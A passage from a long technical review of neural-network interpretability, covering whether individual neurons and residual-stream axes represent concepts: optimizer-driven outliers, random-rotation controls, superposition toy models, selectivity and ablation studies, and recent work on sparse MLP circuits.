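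In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), Kaul, Ma and colleagues kept the Adam optimizer but changed the coordinates it works in. Their version, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient of each set of weights, computes Adam's averages and update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. They tested it on a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters and two changes to the architecture: a normalisation step with a single scale for all coordinates, and softmax-1, a modified attention rule that lets an attention head give low weight to every word instead of making the weights add up to 1. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

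| Optimizer | Normalisation | Attention rule | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one scale | softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | one scale | softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one scale | usual | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | a scale per coordinate, without LayerNorm's centring | softmax-1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |

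With both architectural changes in place, rotating Adam's coordinates removes the outliers almost completely and barely worsens prediction. (Maes and colleagues found that rotation did real harm, but their 16% figure is for rotating all of a model's weights together, and rotations within single layers did less harm.) The last three rows show that Adam isn't the whole explanation. Restoring a separate scale for each coordinate brings back the outliers, even though Adam no longer works in those coordinates. That makes some sense, because multiplying each coordinate by its own scale doesn't commute with rotation either. With the usual attention rule, the outliers that remain are mostly at the first position in the text. In a model trained for longer, kurtosis was 446 at that position and 20 at later ones.

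*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) also found that architecture and optimizer jointly affect kurtosis. Its figures aren't comparable with the others because it computed kurtosis from each coordinate's typical size over many inputs, which gives a minimum of 1. A standard 125-million-parameter transformer trained with AdamW, the most common variant of Adam, had a kurtosis of 61.4. Replacing AdamW with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it updates during training, lowered this to 5.1. Keeping AdamW but removing the normalisation layers, with some other changes to keep training stable, lowered it to 12.0. Doing both lowered it to 1.2 and also gave the lowest perplexity of the four models.

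He et al. found that normalisation contributed to outliers even in a version with no learned scales, which treats all directions alike. This is hard to explain by geometry alone. They think normalisation layers make the activation vectors of different inputs too similar, which encourages outliers.

Outliers may also grow with longer training. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) compared three image models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, each trained more extensively than the one before, and found that outliers grew from each model to the next. They attribute this to prolonged training with AdamW, but the three models differ in other ways too. When they continued training SigLIP2 with Muon, an optimizer that Singh groups with gradient descent, large outliers remained. We would expect this if Adam had produced them, because an optimizer without preferred axes has no particular tendency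 to move existing features off the axes.

### An axis can stand out without standing for a concept

These experiments measure how large the coordinates are, but a large coordinate may not represent anything. Kaul et al. observed that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input text, and hypothesise that they are artefacts of the optimizer and correspond to no meaningful feature. A coordinate with the same large value for every review can't distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Similarly, He et al. found that in one of their models, the layer with the most extreme outliers was also the one where different inputs had the most similar activation vectors.

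None of these studies checked whether smaller variations in an outlier coordinate track something in the text, so the hypothesis could be wrong for some coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence against it. Some features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once, seemed to line up with the outlier coordinates. Elhage and colleagues also point out that a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that a model has no privileged basis, since features with bell-shaped activations could lie on the axes without raising it. High kurtosis is good evidence that training favours certain axes, but finding out what those axes represent requires a different test.

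### How free is the choice of axes?

If a concept had to lie along particular axes for the model to work, forcing the model to use other axes should hurt its performance. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer with 125 million parameters and trained the model with it. A training penalty kept the first half of the network from writing in the directions that determine the next word. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage averaged 26.3%, compared with 26.6% for ordinary models. Scores on a grammar test were also about the same.

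Five of the 13 rotations only reordered coordinates and flipped signs, so they kept the original axes. The case for free choice depends on the other eight, which mixed all the coordinates. Oskin left out two failed runs with such rotations, but four of nine ordinary runs also failed, so the exclusion doesn't obviously favour the rotated models.

Oskin also compared ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point. After aligning the models' output directions, he found that their internal directions for concepts were about 90 degrees apart, roughly as expected by chance. The choice of axes in the residual stream therefore seems largely free. If a concept sits on one coordinate there, the reason probably lies in how the model was trained, not in the concept. This conclusion does not extend to MLP neurons or LSTM cells, because Oskin's rotation acts between layers and leaves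 the activation functions in place.

### What this means for the sentiment neuron

Two parts of Radford and colleagues' setup could have favored individual cells. The model's gates act on each cell separately, and Adam, the optimizer, adjusts each weight separately. Retraining the model in the usual way can't separate these effects, because both allow the network to reorder its cells and flip their signs, as happened in the retrained models, but not to rotate them.

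No one seems to have published a retraining of the sentiment model with plain gradient descent or in rotated coordinates, so Adam's role in that model is untested. A version of OrthoAdam would test it well, because it would move the optimizer's axes and leave the cells as they are. If one cell still predicted sentiment about as well, the architecture would be enough to put sentiment on one cell. The autoencoder results suggest this is the more likely outcome, since activation functions aligned those networks without Adam. But an autoencoder for small images is weak evidence about a large LSTM trained on text.

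A cell's forget gate or Adam could explain why a feature lies on an axis, but neither limits how many features can lie on the same one. A network with 4,096 cells that represents many more than 4,096 features could align each one with an axis and still have several on each cell. A cell that holds sentiment for either reason might therefore also hold something unrelated.

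## Do neurons match concepts better than random directions do?

The experiments on outliers don't show whether the favoured coordinates line up with concepts. Researchers can test this by rotating the activation vectors at random, finding the new axis that best matches the concept, and comparing it with the best-matching original neuron. If the new axis matches just as well, the neuron's match is no evidence that neurons fit the concept better than random directions do. Studies of single neurons often omit this control, and none of the work on the sentiment neuron discussed above seems to include it.

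### Why a random axis can look like a concept neuron

Suppose a layer has 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, and a concept lies along one direction w. If we rotate the axes at random, a typical axis is almost perpendicular to w, with a cosine of about 0.04. But the axis closest to w, out of all 768, will usually have a cosine of about 0.12.

How well that axis tracks the concept depends on how much the activations vary along w. If they vary k times as much along w as along any other direction, an axis with cosine c has a correlation with the concept of

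r = kc / √(k²c² + 1 − c²)

For c = 0.12, this gives r = 0.12 when k = 1 and r = 0.77 when k = 10. A neuron that correlates at 0.77 with a concept would be extraordinary in the first case and unremarkable in the second. No fixed threshold can distinguish the two cases, but a comparison with randomly rotated axes can, because rotation keeps the spread of the activations and changes only the axes.

Researchers have to repeat the search after the rotation, because comparing the best of 768 neurons with a single random direction would favour the neurons through selection alone.

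### From random directions to rotated detectors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made an early version of this comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers at the time often interpreted a unit by finding the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues applied this method to single units and to random directions, both in a network that classifies handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The images looked equally coherent for units and random directions. In the digit network, one random direction picked out a row of 2s, and another picked out almost only 5s. They concluded that the whole space of activations carries the meaning, rather than the individual units.

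They judged the images by eye, though, and looked only at the most extreme ones. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet already showed how misleading a unit's top images can be. Random directions might also pass this test simply because a trained digit network places images of the same digit close together, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain mostly one or two digits. The result may therefore reflect the weakness of the method more than the merits of random directions. That is still a problem for anyone who had used the method to argue that units are special.

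In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score instead of visual judgement. For each unit, they marked the parts of images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with regions that people had labelled with one of 1,197 concepts, such as "lamp" or "crosswalk". The score was the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, and they counted how many different concepts had a detector in each layer.

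They applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to recognise places. After a random rotation, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number gradually. As in the toy network, the rotation lost no information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeats the test on two more AlexNets, one trained on a different set of places and one on objects. The number fell significantly in both.

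The 0.04 threshold is low, since a unit's region and a concept's region of the same size need to share only about 8% of their area. But the same threshold was used for the rotated axes, and most of the concepts still no longer had a detector. This is good evidence that units in these image networks match human concepts better than random directions do. It doesn't show that the networks depend on those units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units.

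A language model's residual stream is a harder test because the model doesn't apply an activation function to each coordinate, the way AlexNet does to each unit.

### Twelve language models under rotation

De Varda and colleagues ran the control on 12 language models from six families, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers recorded residual-stream activations for sentences and words, and compared the coordinates with those of other language models, with human brain responses, and with linguistic features such as how pleasant a word is.

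For the comparisons with other models and with features, they used 60% of the stimuli to choose the coordinate most strongly correlated with each target, positively or negatively. They then measured that coordinate's correlation on a separate 20%. The separate stimuli are needed because the best of many coordinates will seem to match a target by luck. With 376 training sentences, the best of 768 pure-noise coordinates would correlate at about 0.17 with any target, but at about zero on new sentences.

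They did this for the native axes and for ten random rotations, whose scores they averaged. They also used gradient descent to learn an "optimal" rotation, the one that gave the best matches. They used the remaining 20% of the stimuli to decide when to stop this search, and scored the result on the same held-out data as the others.

Matching units across networks goes back to *Convergent Learning* (2015), which tests whether one network's units can be reordered to align one-to-one with another's. De Varda and colleagues use a looser rule that lets several targets share a coordinate. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows that such rules make wide layers look similar to everything, because wide layers offer more candidates. This makes absolute scores hard to compare between models, but it doesn't bias the comparison between native and rotated axes, because rotation doesn't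 change the number of candidates.

When the researchers compared Pythia-160M with the other models, the average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The native axes did better in all 12 pairs, with an average advantage of 0.021. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds matched each other somewhat better, at 0.30, but lost about as much under rotation. (This is compatible with Oskin's finding that concept directions differ between seeds, because the matching ignores a coordinate's position in the list.)

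The native axes do recur across models, but more than 90% of the measured agreement remains when random axes replace them. Based on the squared correlations, the best native coordinate accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in its target, and the best rotated one for roughly 6%.

Neurons also matched brain activity better than rotated directions did. In two fMRI experiments, rotation reduced the average correlation with voxels in language areas from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

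The tests on linguistic features are the most relevant to concept neurons. The grammar, word-ending and category tests each check whether a coordinate separates correct examples from incorrect ones. The other two tests use people's ratings of 13,372 words.

| Feature | Average native advantage over random | Models with an advantage | Correlation after optimal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
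| Grammar, 12 tests | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Ratings on six senses, such as sight and touch | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Ratings of valence, arousal and dominance | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The last row is the closest to sentiment because its score includes valence, which is how pleasant a word's meaning is. It is also the least consistent result, since three models showed no native advantage. Halfway through the models' layers, the average advantage was only 0.019, and it appeared in 7 of 12 models. The score averages valence with arousal (how stirring a word is) and dominance (how much in control it makes people feel), so the advantage for valence alone could be larger or smaller. Rating single words also differs from judging the tone of a whole review.

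Every feature still shows an average advantage, which would be unlikely if the residual stream's axes were arbitrary. The statistical tests treat the 12 models as independent, although four are versions of GPT-2 and three are versions of Mamba. Models in the same family are likely to give similar results, so the evidence is a little weaker than 12 separate replications would be.

### How far the native axes are from the best ones

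The optimal rotation beat the native axes on every target in all 12 models. In the feature tests and the comparisons between models, that gap was much larger than the gap between the native axes and random ones. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical".

A rotation can turn any direction into an axis, so finding the best rotation for a single feature is essentially the same as training a linear probe and using its direction as an axis. The large gap therefore means that a weighted combination of coordinates tracks these features much better than any one coordinate does.

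The researchers also fitted one rotation to all 16 feature tasks together, to check whether the optimal rotation had an unfair advantage because it could be different for each feature. The scores barely changed. For valence, arousal and dominance, the correlation was 0.598 with the shared rotation and 0.603 with a separate one. This isn't very surprising, because the tasks contain only 23 separate targets and the smallest models have 768 axes. The result shows that one set of axes could work well for all these features and that training didn't produce it, but not that one set could work for the thousands of other features a language model may need.

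The researchers also tested how a probe's weights are spread over the coordinates. They trained linear probes with a penalty on squared weights instead of an L1 penalty, and computed the kurtosis of the weights, the same measure that Elhage and colleagues applied to activations. In every model, kurtosis was higher on the native axes than after random rotations, for both the yes-or-no features and the ratings.

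The high kurtosis of the probe weights fits the small advantage of single coordinates, since it suggests that information about a feature is somewhat concentrated. De Varda and colleagues also claim that the model itself reads each feature from a small subset of units. But the weights come from a probe they trained, and the model's later layers may use the same information differently. High kurtosis also doesn't mean that a few coordinates are enough, as the gap between native and optimal shows.

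### When does the advantage appear?

De Varda and colleagues also tracked the native advantage during training, using Pythia models of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each of 29 checkpoints, they compared two models of the same size that differed in random seed and training data order. Before training, the average advantage was 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end, it had grown at every model size, to an average of 0.014. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

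The near-zero advantage before training rules out the simplest architectural explanation, that the network's structure alone makes coordinates match between models. Architecture could still matter once training begins. Even MLP neurons, which have their own activation function, start with random weights, so there is no reason for a neuron in one untrained model to respond to the same things as a neuron in another. Several explanations therefore predict a near-zero advantage at the start.

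*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows how architecture and task could together make the units of two networks match. Suppose both networks apply an activation function to each unit separately, and a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's both before and after that step. An activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, for example, has a bend at a particular point on each unit's axis. If the two networks' axes didn't match, the bends would fall in different places, and no linear map could remove the difference. The units must therefore match, apart from their order and scale, as long as the task uses their bends.

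Yamins and Nayebi also show that if solving the task requires at least m such units in a layer of width d, then at least a fraction m/d of the axes must match. Harder tasks need more units and so leave less freedom. The theorem assumes that the linear maps between the networks are exact, although they also derive approximate versions. In this account, the optimizer plays no special role.

The theorem doesn't cover the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest that its coordinates may inherit their behaviour from MLP neurons. A coordinate that gets most of its input from a few neurons will respond to much the same things as those neurons, and if the neurons recur across models, so will the coordinate. The researchers name the Adam optimizer as a possible contributor, but they haven't tested the idea.

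The training curve can't separate these causes because, as training goes on, a model sees more text and its optimizer makes more updates while its MLP neurons become more specialised. Retraining with OrthoAdam, the test suggested above for the sentiment model, would help separate them, as would keeping Adam and changing the text. De Varda and colleagues used models that others had already trained, so they varied neither the optimizer nor the text.

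### Are vision and hearing different?

The native axes seem to matter more in networks that process images or sounds than in language models. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; full study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) that axes were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. De Varda and colleagues, who used the same matching method, report that the native axes in that study came much closer to the optimal rotation than those of language models did.

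Khosla and colleagues also report practical benefits of these axes, including fewer active neurons and shorter wiring to downstream neurons. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may favour a more mixed code, because each activation vector has to carry word meaning, grammar and conversation topic together. They leave open whether the difference comes from language itself or from current language models.

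The difference between the image and language results could also come from the kind of unit tested. Convolutional image networks usually apply an activation function to each unit, while the residual stream does not. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of language models would help to separate the effect of the unit type from the effect of switching from images to text. Until someone does, the small advantage in the residual stream shouldn't be taken as an estimate for MLP neurons, or for LSTM cells such as the sentiment neuron.

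### Beating a random axis does not make a neuron selective

Suppose a layer holds 100 independent features of equal strength, and one coordinate is an equal mixture of two of them, valence and word frequency. Its correlation with valence is 0.71, while the best of 100 randomly rotated axes would typically reach only about 0.27. The coordinate easily passes the random-direction control even though half of its variance comes from word frequency.

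De Varda and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic (responding to only one thing). Their score measures how well a coordinate tracks a chosen feature, but not what else changes that coordinate or how many other coordinates carry the same feature.

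## Can a neuron track a concept without isolating it?

A neuron that responds equally to valence and word frequency tracks valence well without isolating it. How common such neurons are depends on how many features (properties of the input) a network represents and how it fits them into its neurons. Mixed neurons like this are easy to miss because the usual tests for concept neurons are bad at revealing what else a neuron responds to.

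### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, though people often treat the two words as synonyms.

In the rotated toy network, for example, both units responded to sentiment and to length, so both were polysemantic. But the network held only two features, at right angles to each other in two dimensions, and undoing the rotation gave each feature its own unit again. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, contrast this case with one where the features' directions overlap. If a network stores three features in two dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there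 are only two axes.

Neurons can also look mixed because of what they compute. A network can multiply x by y by computing (x + y)² and (x − y)², subtracting the second from the first, and dividing by 4. The unit for (x + y)² is large when either x or y is large, so anyone who expected one unit for x and one for y would call it polysemantic. Or a neuron may track a single concept that the observer doesn't know. A unit that tracked the entropy of a gas would rise when the gas was heated or mixed with another gas, and these triggers would look unrelated to someone who doesn't know thermodynamics.

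The reverse does hold. If a layer's neurons respond to many more features than there are neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

### How more features than dimensions can fit

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to see when they would use this extra room. The input is a list x of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

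x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much an error on it costs.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With W = (1, 0), the first feature gets the whole dimension and the network drops the second. With W = (1, −1), the features share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0). If only the second is active, at 0.8, then h = −0.8 and the reconstruction is (0, 0.8), so both cases are reconstructed exactly. But if both features are active at 0.8, then h = 0 and the reconstruction loses both. Sharing therefore causes errors only when the features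 occur together.

A short calculation shows when sharing is worthwhile. Suppose the features are active independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the first is r times as important as the second. If the network drops the second feature and always guesses its average value, the expected loss is p₂/3 − p₂²/4. If the features share the dimension, with no bias, the expected loss is p₁p₂(1 + r)/6. Having the dimension to itself is therefore better for the first feature than sharing when

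p₁(1 + r) > 2 − 1.5p₂

With r = 3 and a rare second feature (p₂ = 0.01), the right-hand side is 1.985. If the first feature is active 80% of the time, the left-hand side is 3.2, and the best solution gives the first feature the whole dimension and drops the rare one. If it is active only 5% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.2, and sharing the dimension is better. Giving the dimension to the rare feature alone would be much worse in both cases.

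Larger toy models behaved similarly. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it couldn't filter out the interference between features.

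They also took five equally important features whose directions formed a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and varied how often one of them was active. When it was active more often, the other directions moved away from it, leaving it more room. When it was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best solution dropped it.

### Which features get a neuron to themselves?

A feature with its own dimension doesn't necessarily have its own neuron. In this toy model, no activation function acts on h, so the axes of h are no more special than those of the residual stream. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, giving h = ReLU(Wx). They trained this version with ten features and five neurons, making each feature three-quarters as important as the one before.

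| How often each feature is active | Neurons that represent only one feature |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | 5 of 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 of 5 |
| 15% | 2 of 5 |
| 12% | 1 of 5 |
| 8% or less | none |

In the second row, the three neurons represent the three most important features. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so they show the ideal solution more than the typical one. The model is also a little artificial, because the ReLU in its hidden layer doesn't help the network, and training leads to solutions that bypass it where possible.

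Scherlis and colleagues avoided that problem with a network whose neurons perform a useful computation. The network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons to handle each feature separately. Suppose there are N features and D dimensions, and all but one of the features are equally important. The remaining feature gets a full dimension, however sparse the features are, if it is at least (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as each of the others. With 10,000 features and 4,096 dimensions, that ratio is only about 2.4. Features much less important than the rest get no share of any dimension.

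These results suggest a selection effect in the search for concept neurons. Almost every product review expresses sentiment, and knowing it helps predict many of the words that follow. Features this frequent and useful are the most likely to get their own dimension. A concept that appears in one review in ten thousand is more likely to share a dimension or be missing. If so, the sentiment neuron is close to the easiest case and a poor guide to rare concepts.

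This is an inference from toy models, and nobody has shown that it explains the sentiment neuron. The toy features are mostly independent of each other, which is rarely true of real ones, and it's unclear how to measure a feature's importance in a real language model. The inference also fits poorly with the finding that the other cells in Radford and colleagues' network could replace the sentiment unit almost completely, since the toy model gains nothing from copying a feature that already has its own dimension. Those cells may hold features that merely accompany sentiment, such as complaints about delivery, but the toy model doesn't show whether they do.

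In its results, features that occur together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tended to share a dimension, because they couldn't interfere with each other. If large networks do the same, any other feature a sentiment unit responds to is likely to be one that doesn't appear in reviews, so a test set of reviews would miss it, however large the set was.

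### Why a balanced test can mislead

Test sets for concept neurons usually contain similar numbers of examples with and without the concept. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of passages that contain a concept and on 5% of passages that don't. If the concept appears in a fraction q of all passages, then the unit's precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is

0.9q / (0.9q + 0.05(1 − q))

| | Concept in half of passages | Concept in 1% of passages |
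|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |

Of 10,000 ordinary passages, 100 contain the concept, and the unit fires on 90 of those. It also fires on 495 of the other 9,900. About 85% of its firings are therefore mistakes, even though the same unit did well on the balanced test. Accuracy doesn't reveal this. It rises slightly, to about 95%, but a unit that never fired would be 99% accurate.

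To reach 90% precision on the ordinary passages, the unit could fire on no more than about 0.1% of those without the concept. At that rate, a balanced test with 1,000 such passages would produce about one false alarm, which is too few to measure the rate reliably. Even if the unit fired on none of the 1,000, its true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean a precision of about 75%. Sentiment in reviews doesn't have this problem because favourable and unfavourable reviews are both common.

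Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a real example in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* when they looked for MLP neurons that detect the titles of scientific papers. One neuron had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of titles found, above 0.95 when tested against randomly chosen text. But titles accounted for less than half of all its activations, and most of the rest were section headings. The neuron therefore represents a broader concept than the test suggested, though it probably isn't polysemantic, since titles and headings are closely related. This is milder than the 15% case, but the neuron would have passed most tests easily.

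### Do networks depend on their selective units?

If selective neurons are how a network isolates concepts, removing them ought to do more damage than removing others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They compared each unit's average activation on its strongest class, μ_max, with its average on all the other classes, μ_rest, and defined its selectivity as

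(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 0.6 on images of the digit 3 and 0.2 on other digits has a selectivity score of 0.5. Units were then set to zero one at a time to measure how much the network's loss rose. In a network that classifies digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, which is close to zero. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. The negative correlation came mainly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

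Morcos and colleagues mention the sentiment neuron as one of the selective units researchers like to highlight, and they warn that studying such units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity for whole classes, and they acknowledge that units selective for features might behave differently.

Later work found larger effects by looking at each class separately. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes a unit that responds to beds, in an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in overall accuracy. For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least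 one class by more than 10 points, and removing more selective units tended to do more damage of this kind. Some of the drop in the worst of 365 classes will be due to chance, but chance wouldn't make the damaged classes match what the unit responds to, as they did for beds, waterfalls and wheels.

A trained network can therefore depend on a selective unit for the relevant class. But removing units after training can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, penalized selectivity during training. In one image classifier, units became about 2.5 times less selective with no loss of accuracy, and reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In another classifier, a moderate reduction improved accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every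 network they tried.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only rotated the selective directions away from the units, which would leave the network's representation unchanged in every way that matters here. They found that even the most selective combinations of units had become less selective. So these networks classified images well without isolating classes on units. It would be a stretch to apply this directly to sentiment in a language model, but it undermines the idea that a network has to isolate a concept to use it.

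Antverg and Belinkov found that the best predictors of a grammatical attribute in M-BERT aren't always the coordinates the model uses. Ranking coordinates by how much their average activation differs between, say, masculine and feminine words was the simplest and most effective way to find those that affect the output. Shifting 50 of these coordinates put 37% of Spanish words in the wrong gender, but it also caused other errors in a further 12% of predictions, which suggests that the coordinates carry more than gender. Zeroing coordinates revealed little, since the researchers could usually zero about 400 of the 768 in an early layer without changing the output.

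### Does a neuron mean the same thing in different texts?

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether a neuron's apparent meaning stays the same when the dataset changes. They studied the 768 residual-stream coordinates of BERT, a transformer, at its last layer, using the vector for the marker that opens each sentence. They drew about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and, for a given coordinate, read the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most.

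In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 asked about the meanings of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they showed characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had looked at only one of these datasets could have been quite confident in the interpretation it suggested. The coordinates the researchers studied averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

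Random directions gave the same result, so this doesn't prove that the coordinates are polysemantic. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of coordinates and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen groups of sentences. As with the handwritten digits, the network places similar inputs close together. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences farthest along a direction differ from one dataset to another. Much of the apparent meaning therefore comes from the dataset and the method.

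Some patterns did hold in all four datasets. For 1.6% of the pairs of coordinates and words tested, the word became steadily more frequent along the coordinate in every dataset, or steadily less frequent in every dataset. This would almost never happen by chance. But many of the words were very common ones like "can" and "is", so even for these pairs it's hard to say what concept the coordinate might represent.

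Later work used much larger samples than the top few sentences and studied MLP neurons instead of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For small k, they used a method that provably finds the best set of neurons, partly because Antverg and Belinkov had found that a strong classifier can perform well even with poorly chosen neurons.

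In the early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors" and "social security". Many single neurons almost perfectly distinguished a phrase from text that contained only one of its two words. But when the researchers ran the models on much more text, those neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One that fired on "prime factors" also fired on "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so its top examples would also have given a wrong answer about what it responds to.

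The models could still identify the phrases. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each fired on many other things, but whose sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 on "social security", 2 on an unrelated phrase that differs for each neuron, and 0 on everything else. Any cut-off on a single neuron that is low enough to include "social security" also includes that neuron's unrelated phrase. The sum is 3 for "social security" and 2 for each unrelated phrase, so a cut-off of 2.5 along this combined direction picks out "social security" alone.

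That looks like superposition, but needing several neurons isn't always a sign of it. A model might identify living female footballers by combining three clean neurons, for "living", "female" and "footballer". A probe would then do badly with one neuron and well with three, just as for "social security". To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at what each neuron does on its own.

Gurnee and colleagues found much cleaner neurons in the middle layers. Some fired almost only in French text, code written in Go, or patent documents. The researchers had guessed that such features would get their own neurons because they affect the prediction of nearly every word in a document. The selection effect is based on the same reasoning. The result supports that reasoning, although it isn't a systematic comparison of frequent and rare concepts.

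Even neurons that seem specific to one concept may not be monosemantic. One neuron that responds to French text also fires on French names in English text, and a random sample could easily miss a very rare trigger. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%. The French neuron there may be just as selective, but other neurons probably carry much of the same information, since the model predicted French almost as well without it.

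More recent methods no longer assume that a neuron has one meaning. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, describe polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models. Their system sorts a neuron's activations into groups, explains each group separately, and revises the explanations after checking them against the activations. These explanations matched the activations significantly better than ones written in a single pass. We would expect this result if many neurons have several meanings, but a longer description with more chances for revision should fit better anyway. Other work from 2026 also argues that MLP neurons are cleaner than this result suggests.

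## Are neurons in current language models cleaner than superposition suggests?

The evidence that neurons don't isolate concepts cleanly comes mostly from older models, toy networks and residual-stream coordinates. In 2026, several research teams re-examined MLP neurons with newer models and better tools, and found them much easier to interpret than the literature on superposition had suggested. Most of these findings concern small groups of neurons, so conclusions about a single neuron require some care.

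### About 200 neurons for "is" or "are"

A language model has to detect that "The parents" is plural to follow it with "are" rather than "is". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of MLP neurons that could do this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons. Researchers call such a set a circuit.

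To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average over many sentences. They then measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. Suppose the gap is 4 in the intact model, 0 when every neuron is at its average, and 3.8 when only the circuit still works normally. The circuit's faithfulness is then

(3.8 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.95

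They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their average values and leaving all other neurons unchanged. If the gap fell to 0.2, the circuit's completeness score would be 0.05. A low score is good because it means the neurons outside the circuit can't do the task without it.

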